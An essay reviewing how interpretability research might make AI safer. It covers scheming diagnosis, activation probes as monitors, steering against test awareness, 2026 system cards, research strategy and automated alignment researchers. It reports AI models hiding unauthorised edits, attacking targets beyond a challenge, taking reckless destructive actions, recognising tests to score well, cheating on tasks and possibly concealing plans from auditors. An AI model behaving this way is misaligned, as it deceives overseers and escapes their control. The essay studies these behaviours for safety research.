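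Ngo's case for science depends less on particular uses. He considers principled science more robustly positive than other safety work, meaning it is likely to do good under many different assumptions about the future. But understanding can also make AI more capable, as it did with induction heads. Olah accepted that deliberate design would probably speed up AI and bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm. Ngo's claim depends on the same bet, and nobody has measured the two effects against each other.

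### The critique of August 2023

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post from August 2023, disputed nearly all of these hopes. It began as a reply to Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might help. The post argued that people could usually achieve the same aims better without interpretability. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, the post argued, the discovery would most likely have come from ordinary prompting.

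One plan the author criticised was "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. The author argued that a single feature is neither good nor bad. A feature for guns may belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. Many important abilities are also made of harmless parts. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, includes knowing the date and what the user needs, and a model without this knowledge would be much less useful.

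Auditing for deception seemed even less promising. The post quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model might obey its overseers to gain influence and make no plan to seize power until it had an opportunity, so an auditor who examined it earlier would find no such plan.

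The author also complained that interpretability explains phenomena only after somebody has found them by other means. For instance, researchers measured performance during training and found that models suddenly become good at copying patterns. They connected this change with induction heads only afterward.

Much of the critique has held up. In *AuditBench*, varied prompts found planted flaws more often than tools that read the model's internals. With real flaws, studying internals has mostly helped to explain odd behavior that people had already seen. Hubinger's argument still applies to any attempt to declare a model safe by inspecting it. But the critique's author also wrote that nobody had learned anything about deception from interpretability, and doubted that steering vectors could reliably counter it. Two years later, without needing a list of all the model's features, Anthropic used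 steering to show that Sonnet 4.5's perfect record on tests depended partly on its awareness of being tested.

### Telling a scheming model from a confused one

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team published theories of impact that are much less ambitious than those challenged in the critique. The team doesn't expect interpretability to find everything, so it chose uses that don't require a complete explanation of a model.

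Suppose a model working as a programmer puts a security hole into the code that monitors it. It may be scheming, or it may have made a mistake. The developers write down both explanations, look for evidence that would distinguish them, and respond to the one the evidence supports. If the model was scheming, they should raise the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly. If it made a mistake, they should still repair the code and take precautions, but they shouldn't raise the alarm.

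The DeepMind researchers describe the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". To prove a model safe, somebody would have to rule out a hidden plan anywhere in the network and for every possible input. To explain one incident, investigators need only enough evidence for one explanation of one action. Suppose they start by thinking that scheming is unlikely, with odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. They then make three independent findings, each six times as likely if the model was scheming as if it was confused. The odds become

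1/19 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 216/19

which is a probability of about 92%. If all three findings depend on the same mislabelled SAE feature, however, they count as one finding at most, and the probability is no higher than 24%. This is why evidence from internals is most useful when it comes on top of evidence from behaviour, since the two kinds are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.

When a model reasons at length, investigators also have to find which step influenced the model's behavior. In work that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers cut a chain of thought just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. If the model plants the security hole in 10 of the continuations from before the sentence and in 70 of those from after it, the sentence clearly contributed. Investigators can then study that step more closely,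 though nobody yet has a satisfactory way to reverse-engineer the whole computation behind a long chain of thought.

A recent test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, but in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. As with Gemini and the shutdown script, unclear instructions seem to explain most of the behaviour.

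But Astra also often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced it. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed to be fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. Its written reasoning isn't enough to establish what it believed, because other companies' models had described real surroundings as simulated before taking actions outside their task. AISI is running further experiments. Someone with access to Astra's activations could try suppressing any belief that the targets were fake and see whether the attacks continued.

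Diagnosis is the weakest step in this theory of impact. Investigators can't check their diagnosis of a real incident against a known answer, and those who practise on model organisms can't be sure that planted motives resemble natural ones. They also can't begin until somebody has noticed an incident. The DeepMind researchers add that strong evidence of scheming would be valuable even to people who expect alignment to fail and want AI progress to slow, because it could help others to take a warning seriously. Companies and governments would then also have to act on the evidence.

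### Repairing weak points in other safety work

Interpretability can also make AI safer by improving other safety methods. Researchers find a gap in an existing method and use the model's internals to close it, so that the method catches problems it would have missed.

Developers put a great deal of work into behavioural tests but lose much of the benefit if the model recognises them as tests. More realistic tests help for a while, but the DeepMind team expects models to recognise these too. Steering a model to stop treating a scenario as a test has different weaknesses, so it may still work when realistic tests fail.

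Researchers who invent a safety technique could also compare a model before and after applying it. Suppose they train a model to be more honest and its test scores rise. If the comparison shows that the model mainly changed how often it hedges, they know the technique needs improvement. The team suggests similar checks for the chain of thought. It has been a surprisingly useful record of what models are doing, but a change in training could easily spoil it. Interpretability researchers could develop better measures of how much it reveals and find out what would damage it.

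They could also clarify what safety researchers are trying to achieve. People talk about a model's beliefs and goals as they would about a person's, and hope the words fit. One study the team admires asked whether a model really believes a false fact it has learned from invented documents. If the model merely repeats the fact when asked, researchers who use such documents to give a model organism a hidden goal may be studying a model that only imitates having that goal.

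The weakest step is confirming that the repair has worked. If a steered model misbehaves, the steering may have revealed how the model acts in real use or disturbed it in some other way. Anthropic's comparison with random features partly addressed this worry. Good behavior under steering is harder to interpret, because the model may be good or may still internally represent the situation as a test but no longer mention it.

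### Cheap monitoring with probes

A company that wants to catch people misusing its model could have a second language model read every conversation, but this would be expensive. A probe costs very little because it uses activations the first model already computes. The company can run the probe on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to the second model.

Suppose users send 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it passes about 101,000 requests, or 1% of the traffic, to the second model. If the second model has the same error rates on those requests, it flags about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

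*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research at Google on combining probes with a language model instructed to look for misuse. This combination gave the best accuracy for little compute. Long conversations were difficult for probes, so the researchers designed one that could handle them. The probes also needed varied training data to work well on many kinds of text. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini, so for misuse, this theory of impact has gone from research to a product.

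Google DeepMind, in a job advertisement for its applied interpretability team, described an earlier project by Conmy that required solving difficult problems in the highly optimised code that runs Gemini. Later projects can reuse what he built. When the team compares its methods with baselines, it also considers costs and side effects. A probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it may be the better choice even if a fine-tuned classifier is slightly more accurate.

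Developers could also use probes, which take little compute to run, as one of several checks on a model whose aims they don't trust. The biggest weakness would then be the training data. People can label requests as harmful or harmless, but they have hardly any confirmed examples of a model scheming for its own ends. They could ask a model to lie and train a probe on its answers, but a model that lies on request isn't deceiving the person who asked, so the probe might learn to detect acting instead. The DeepMind researchers say they have found significant conceptual issues with naive approaches to detecting deception.

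### Changing what a model learns

Training determines most of a model's safety properties, so a method that influences training could prevent problems that the other methods only detect. Researchers find the direction for an unwanted concept, then intervene on it during training so the model learns something better.

Casademunt and Juang's method removes the unwanted directions while the model trains, whereas preventative steering adds them. With the training set in which every polite reply also uses British spelling, developers would steer the model towards British spelling throughout training. The steering already produces that spelling, so the model's weights need little change to produce it, but the model still has to learn politeness. When the developers switch off the steering, they should have a polite model with its old spelling.

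Where to intervene depends on which stage of training produces a property. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team had expected a different result and says this one will inform its future safety work. It doesn't claim the same of other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

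The biggest doubt is whether the effect lasts. Google DeepMind's researchers say that enough training pressure will break any such intervention, because at some point it becomes easier for the model to learn the unwanted solution in another way. They are most hopeful about nudging a model towards one of two solutions that fit the data about equally well, which may take only modest pressure. They also see better training data as a strong alternative, since it can often fix a problem without requiring developers to rebuild their training systems around a model's internals.

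### Gao's case for full understanding

Each of these uses relies on a partial view of the model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that a partial view can be badly misleading, and compares it with a common way of fixing software. A programmer who doesn't know why a program fails can add lines that print a few values, run it, guess, and try again, but she learns only a little from each attempt. A debugger lets her pause the program and look at everything in it, and she often discovers that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding of a model to help in the same way when two explanations fit its behaviour equally well, as with a model that may be scheming.

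Gao's other argument is about models that don't exist yet. If developers train a model until it stops lying in tests, the training may have made it more honest, or it may have taught it to recognise the tests. Both models would get the same score, but only the honest one would keep telling the truth in real use. Developers who knew what the training had changed could predict when it would stop working, or would at least have some warning. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who toggles settings until a broken program runs again and has no idea when it will next fail. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they will last long enough.

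This plan begins with small networks that researchers can explain completely. They then extend the methods to large models, find out why a safety technique works on them, and use that explanation to predict when the technique will fail. The weakest step is the extension to large models. Gao concedes that his group's approach can't scale to frontier models, the most capable ones, though he still considers it a useful step towards them. He also mentions Anthropic's method of tracing circuits, which is less rigorous so that it can work on frontier models.

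The commenter who doubted that any person could hold the detail of a large network in mind was also pessimistic because, in practice, it is hard to reach a robust conclusion about one part of a model without studying many others. If a researcher removes a component that supplies the name "Mary", another that normally contributes little may supply it instead, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the first did nothing. Some components also reduce the probability of the answer that the rest of the network supports.

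The commenter considers work toward any weaker goal to be pragmatic already, but likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue. The commenter thinks these projects are more likely to remain useful for very different AI systems, and objects mainly to promising something that is probably impossible.

A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised another possibility, that researchers might be able to explain a model separately for every kind of input without ever finding one explanation that covers them all. This would matter for safety, because developers most need to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. Gao's circuits don't resolve the question, since each explains behaviour on a narrow task.

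A commenter other than Gao argued that full understanding would hold up better against models that hide their reasoning. The commenter reasoned that when developers try to reduce a warning sign, some of the models that stop showing it will have become better at hiding the problem instead of losing it. Pragmatic methods would therefore work only for a limited time, especially if developers train directly against the sign. Someone who fully understood the model could find and correct the cause. Another reply warned that even this argument understates the danger, because a model might keep its harmful reasoning entirely private.

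The argument about warning signs is sound, but the proposed remedy is speculative. Nobody has fully explained a frontier model, so nobody could test whether such explanations hold up when a model is under pressure to hide. The commenter called the existing projects promising, meaning that they could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI, but safety researchers may not have that long.

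### Amodei's diagnostic scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the aim of interpretability to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and other faults. They would then train the model further to fix these faults and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he worried that AI might advance too quickly to allow that much time.

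The claim that scans would work "reliably" is the weakest part of the argument. At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the researchers had found at most about 3%. Doctors can judge how reliable a medical scan is from decades of scans of patients whose illnesses other doctors later confirmed. Interpretability researchers have some planted flaws to test their methods on but very few confirmed natural ones, so they can't say how often a scan would miss a problem.

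With 2027 close, Anthropic's tools look useful but well short of the goal. Its natural language autoencoders produce many false statements, and SAEs helped little in *AuditBench*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reports that the labs still test a model much as they would test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. It also quotes the stated goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which has no target date and is to "discover and understand how large language models work internally" as a foundation for safety.

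### Interpretability in the safety assessments of 2026

All these chains end with a developer acting differently because of what researchers found. Safety assessments regularly included interpretability in 2026, but no model release decision seems to have depended on it.

For the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, published in February, Anthropic's researchers tried three interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour: SAE features; attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output; and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, which would normally be reassuring. A passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, shows that Anthropic did not take this at face value, as other analyses suggested that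 the model could often recognise a test without mentioning it. Interpretability therefore contributed to a warning about a score that would otherwise have looked better than it was.

Anthropic published its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* in April. The online notes *White-Box Interpretability* describe the main tool as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features include ones the researchers labelled "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and used such features to look for cheating, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress.

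Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and covered it up, for example by hiding unauthorised edits from a file's history. Features for concealment and manipulation were active when this happened. This is useful evidence that the model was not merely confused, but people had already seen the cover-ups in its behaviour. Anthropic restricted access to the model. *Overview*, which summarises the card, attributes this to the model's hacking abilities.

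*Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of anonymous notes, reports that Anthropic also kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its staff's agent tools for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen quick checks. The notes also report that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. If the notes are right, interpretability had at least become part of a formal checkpoint, though they describe no case in which it stopped a model from passing.

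Later releases followed the same pattern. Suppressing awareness of being tested reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but Anthropic still released it. *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the Opus 4.8 model card, in which Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, although higher than before Mythos Preview.

The assessment of Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to the diagnosis that DeepMind's researchers want. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This is evidence against an innocent misunderstanding, but it doesn't establish scheming, because a model can knowingly break a rule to finish the job it was given. Investigators may also need a category for overeagerness,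 and a developer would probably respond to it differently than to misunderstanding or scheming.

OpenAI's evidence about Astra's alignment came mainly from its behaviour and its chain of thought. In one assessment, OpenAI had Astra redo the next turn in 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's chain of thought also contains less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's, mostly because it is shorter and leaves more out. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to monitor this reasoning "has no good substitute now".

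OpenAI does use models' internals for narrower purposes. Its defences against hackers for GPT-5.6 include new classifiers that read activations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. When OpenAI measures dangerous abilities, it also uses probes to identify refusals and counts them as successes, because a model that refuses to answer may know the answer, according to a passage quoted in the review *GPT-6 Astra*. If a model solves 50 of 100 problems and refuses 20, its score becomes 70. The adjustment deliberately overestimates what the model can do, and it could push a model over a threshold that requires stronger safeguards.

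Monitoring activations may become more important to OpenAI if the chain of thought keeps getting less informative. Astra's card lists it among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating. The company also promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not yet said where that limit is.

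## Opportunity cost under a deadline

All of these routes to safer AI take time, and a researcher who spends six months on one can't spend them on another. The opportunity cost of her choice is the value of the best alternative she gives up. A project that is likely to help can still be a mistake if another would have helped more by the time help was needed.

Google DeepMind's case for changing direction is largely an argument about opportunity cost. Safety researchers are few, and the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values work that will be useful within two to five, because AGI might arrive that soon. The team believes that research with frequent feedback makes more progress for the same effort, and that the field already does more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies. It therefore concludes that the next researcher to choose a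 project should move towards a safety goal.

This conclusion applies to one more researcher, not the whole field, so someone can accept it and still think that most of the current curiosity-driven projects should continue. The DeepMind team's argument also doesn't depend entirely on the deadline. Even if AGI were twenty years away, they would want tight feedback, because they think long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps.

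### An invented example

Suppose that half a year of directed work always yields 0.5 units of safety. Half a year of exploration has a 2% chance of a find worth 50 units, which is 1 unit on average, but nobody can use a find until two years later. Only exploration done at least two years before the deadline then counts. If the deadline is *T* half-years away, the expected yields are

directed work: 0.5*T*

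exploration: *T* − 4 (or 0, if *T* is below 4)

The table also shows two other cases. In one, too many people examine the same oddities, which halves the chance of a find. In the other, AI agents cut the delay from two years to six months.

| Years to the deadline | Directed work | Exploration | Exploration, crowded | Exploration, short delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
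| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 19 |

Exploration overtakes directed work after four years, or after one year with the shorter delay. If exploration is crowded, it never catches up, because it produces the same 0.5 units per half-year as directed work and starts two years late. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that two people who agree about how valuable discoveries are can still disagree about what to do if one expects a nearer deadline or a more crowded field.

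It also shows why the case for adding explorers needs evidence about what those additional explorers would achieve, beyond exploration's average results. Suppose the first ten explorers each have the 2% chance and the next ten each have only 1%. Over ten years, the twenty average 12 units each, more than the 10 units from directed work. But the second ten average only 8 each, so they would have done more good on directed projects.

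The average poorly describes what will probably happen to an individual. Someone who explores for ten years makes 16 attempts that could produce results in time, each with a 2% chance of success, so she has a 72% chance of finding nothing useful. The chance that ten such people all fail is only 4%. A field can therefore take risks that frighten a doctoral student, and she may choose a safer project than would be best for the field.

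### Time limits as a stopping rule

Explorers also face an opportunity cost every week, because each lead they keep following delays the next one. DeepMind's two-week target, with at most one extension for an explorer who still has no task, is meant to limit this delay. The right period depends on how long the experiments take, what they cost and how many people are involved.

Such a limit is a stopping rule, meaning that the researcher decides before seeing the results when she will quit. Without one, another two weeks always seems short compared with the time already spent, and she can lose a year to repeated extensions.

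Some more invented numbers show when the rule works. Suppose one lead in five is good, and a good lead gives some sign of life in half of all two-week periods. A fresh lead then has a 10% chance of showing something in its first two weeks. If it shows nothing, the chance that it is good falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

and the chance of a sign in the next two weeks is under 6%. After four silent weeks it is about 3%. A new lead still offers 10%, so she should switch. On these numbers, even one extension is a mistake unless she has seen something encouraging.

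Now suppose that good leads never show results in their first two months. Two weeks without results are then no evidence against a lead, and a researcher who follows the rule will drop every good lead she finds. The objection that time limits cut off slow ideas is correct about ideas of this kind. A strict version of the rule might have ended the Assistant project, which had no clear goal for a month or two.

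So the rule depends on how quickly good leads usually show promise. The DeepMind team thinks many researchers tend to persist too long, but gives no count of abandoned leads that later proved good. Such a count would be hard to make, because an abandoned lead can only prove good if somebody else picks it up. Until there is one, it would be sensible for groups to use different limits. If some give a lead two weeks and others give it three months, the field won't miss all the slow ideas.

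### Scarcity, deadlines and feedback

Few people would dispute that researchers are scarce, which makes the choice of strategy matter more but doesn't settle which one to choose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, that the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. They draw nearly the opposite lesson from DeepMind's. In their view, every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is taken from the vaguer and riskier bets that most need human judgement.

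Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two years away or ten. In the invented example, directed work yields 2 units by the early deadline or 10 by the late one, and exploration yields 0 or 16. Exploration has the higher average, 8 units to 6, even though it yields nothing if the deadline is early. But the DeepMind team considers short timelines the most important to influence, and among the easiest to study, since today's models would resemble the dangerous ones more closely. If a unit of safety counts three times as much when the deadline is early, the two strategies tie at 8. With any higher weight, directed work is better. Much of the argument therefore depends on the weight, which is a judgement about where research can change the outcome.

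One commenter on the announcement argued that if there is too little time for the real work, people should try to secure more time rather than do whatever fits into the time left, and that interpretability researchers should consider activism and policy. In the example, more time changes which strategy leads: directed work is ahead 3 to 2 with a three-year deadline, but exploration is ahead 6 to 5 with a five-year one. Interpretability researchers may not be good at getting the deadline extended, however.

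The delay before a finding becomes useful is as uncertain as the deadline. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from late 2023, disagreed about how nearly complete an explanation of a model has to be. One made a rough calculation for GPT-4, the leading model at the time. If people explained less than about 98% of its performance, measured against crude word statistics, the explained part would perform no better than the older GPT-3.5. The abilities that made GPT-4 new, and possibly dangerous, could all lie in the unexplained remainder. Another replied that GPT-4 mostly differed in a few crucial places, which an incomplete explanation might still cover. If the first participant was right, ambitious reverse-engineering would do little for safety until it was almost finished, which would take a long time.

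The premise about feedback is the least controversial, since Gao shares it. It doesn't favour safety tasks, because his measures of faithfulness also give feedback. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participant who was sceptical of the field set a looser condition, that a line of research should either show improving results on some task or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. He also thought it fine for many people never to think about usefulness, as long as some did.

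### Is curiosity over-supplied?

DeepMind's team thinks researchers' personalities and incentives lead to an over-supply of curiosity-driven basic science. Many people find it the most appealing kind of work, so the team expects people to do more of it than its value warrants. The team also has the impression that the habit of forming and testing hypotheses about messy phenomena is more common in interpretability than among people who build frontier language models. It adds that the difference between interpretability and academic machine learning is smaller, and that the supply is hard to judge.

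Supporters and critics of interpretability both describe curiosity as a common motive in the field. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who loves interpretability, says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that practical applications "often get subsumed by the thrill of discovery", and he means it as praise. Critics who want to shrink the field say that it attracts people with a taste for neat explanations. Their agreement is some evidence that curiosity is common, but nobody has counted projects by how researchers chose their next steps, and published papers often don't show how those choices were made.

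Even an accurate count of projects would not show that there is too much curiosity-driven work. If four fifths of projects were curiosity-driven, the best share might be three fifths or nine tenths. Finding out would require comparing what the least valuable explorations add with what the same people would have added on directed projects. The DeepMind researchers have not made this comparison for the field, and they admit that crowding is hard to judge.

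A claim about where one more researcher would be most useful also goes out of date. The post looks forward to a time when its approach is no longer neglected, and it was meant to bring that time closer. If fifty readers each act on the claim, all fifty may switch when ten would have been enough. A student who reads the post a year later needs to check what researchers are working on by then.

Over-supply is therefore the weakest premise, though it is a plausible impression from people who know the field well. It is a good enough reason for a researcher with no strong preference to try a directed project, but not for someone with an unusual idea and a record of good findings to give up that idea.

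### Academic and company researchers

DeepMind's researchers have access to frontier models and their training data, and a lot of computing power. They say they considered these advantages when choosing their own projects but largely left them out of their general advice. They think the advice may suit outsiders even better, because simple methods need less computing power and engineering. One commenter thought the advice suited large laboratories particularly well, because they have the resources to work through a series of impressive tasks, but didn't consider it a bad fit elsewhere.

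Interpretability methods can be used in many settings, since any student can train a probe on an open model, but the opportunity cost depends more on who is doing the research. If a company's safety team spends a month on a puzzle, it may have a month less to examine a model before release. A linguist who studies how a network represents grammar would probably otherwise have studied something else about language, so her work takes no time away from AI safety and might help it. Potts advises the field to diversify away from AI safety and points to the questions interpretability opens in linguistics and cognitive science.

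Access also affects what an outsider can usefully explore. An academic working on an older open model is less likely than a company's own team to stumble on something new, because everyone else who has downloaded the model can explore it too. But she can stay with a question through several product cycles, and a doctoral student has years instead of weeks. Academia therefore suits ideas that take a long time to develop, provided students don't need quick publications to get their next job.

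The academic who already wants to work on safety faces roughly the same choice as DeepMind. The advice to look for new and little-studied behaviour is probably more useful to her than the advice about curiosity, because it reduces crowding whether she follows curiosity or a goal.

### Whether the field deserves its money

Some critics disagree with DeepMind about where the margin lies, because they think interpretability as a whole takes too many resources from other safety work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that more than a decade of talent and millions of dollars have produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They review a series of methods that generated excitement and then disappointed. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers worked intensively for months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla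 and found a group of components involved in one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Their theoretical argument is that an advanced model's behavior can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, and such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, people could have built a far simpler model. A short explanation must leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

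Hendrycks and Hiscott want less money for mechanistic interpretability and a strategy that assumes it will fail, though they don't ask everyone to stop. They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, to which Hendrycks has contributed. This narrows their disagreement with DeepMind considerably. The steering vectors that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months later are very close to what they recommend. The essay therefore argues more against reverse-engineering models from small parts than against working with their internals. A poor record also doesn't settle what the next project is worth, since a field where successes are rare would have the same record for a long time.

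Stephen Casper began criticising the field on more practical grounds in early 2023, in a series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that researchers should judge their tools by whether engineers could use them to find and fix faults, and that the safety community had put too much effort into explaining toy problems. DeepMind's researchers name him among those who made their case earlier. His criticism is a stronger reason to change how interpretability researchers work than to move money out of the field, because a field that judged its tools his way might deserve the money.

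Potts wrote his defence in August 2025 for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised on the next five years of interpretability. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists aren't discouraged from studying. He thinks it's reasonable for someone to hold back and just try to improve models, but says that person should hope somebody else is looking for deeper theories.

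Potts acknowledges that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and a better system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals helped. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. But he would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects the tests to fail as the stakes rise.

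This is a better answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott than the analogy with biology, since it doesn't require interpretability to have produced useful results already. It treats interpretability as insurance, which is worth having if the behavioural tests will probably fail and the tools will probably be ready by the time they do. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, weeks after Potts wrote, supports the first condition and provides one partial success as evidence for the second.

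### A mixed portfolio

Spreading research over several approaches provides insurance in case one fails. It also limits diminishing returns, since the second ten explorers add less than the first ten. A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought it very good that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, and expected the field to benefit as long as both kept publishing.

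Mixing strategies across groups makes more sense than mixing them within every project. A team that reverse-engineers small networks needs different skills and more patience than one that audits a new model each season, and a group of five that tried both might do neither well. Publishing is important, though, because if a company finds something by exploring and keeps it private, other groups can't apply it and may spend months finding it again.

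Nobody runs this portfolio, since each group chooses for itself and funders see only part of the field. In the 2023 dialogue, the sceptical participant compared support for interpretability to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises an industry that can't yet compete. He was happy with substantial subsidies on this basis, but insisted that somebody eventually compare interpretability with rival methods. A funder could apply this by paying for an approach for some years without requiring it to beat any baseline, and saying at the start when the comparison will take place. Stokes's use-inspired research would fit these terms well.

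### Automated researchers in April 2026

The commenter who gave ambitious interpretability ten years was also counting on AI to do some of the work. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues said automated research was already practical for problems where a computer can grade the outcome.

Their problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as people may one day have to train AIs cleverer than themselves. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

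PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, a strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the method produces a model that gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' better methods used interpretability. It searched the strong model's activations, without using any labels, for a direction that seemed to track the truth, then gave the teacher's labels more weight where they agreed with that direction.

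Anthropic's study summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If that holds more widely, it weakens one of DeepMind's reasons for caution about curiosity-driven research, since cheap agents could explore even without Lindsey's taste.

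But the agents' success didn't fully carry over. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the second-best made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

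### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

The follow-up study is closer to the everyday work of a safety team. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to repair, including flattery, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the measure of success. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower new title fits the evidence better.

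For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work and its colleagues' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

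share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

It combined these shares with a geometric mean. If one benchmark rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and another from 0.5 to 0.6, the shares are 0.75 and 0.2, and the combined score is √(0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 0.39. If the second benchmark doesn't improve, the combined score is 0. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

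The best methods improved all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results from searching with only one benchmark did not carry over. The premise about feedback therefore needs qualifying, because a fast score can speed up progress towards the wrong goal.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors it trains on, while the researchers received $150.

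Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring also penalized single attempts heavily, because failing one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The study shows that many low-effort attempts beat one high-effort attempt when a computer can grade them, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas.

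Starting agents from a human idea didn't help either. The 30 runs that began with one had results similar to the 30 that didn't. The authors suggest that current agents may not need direction from experienced researchers, but people had already directed them a great deal by choosing the faults and building the benchmarks.

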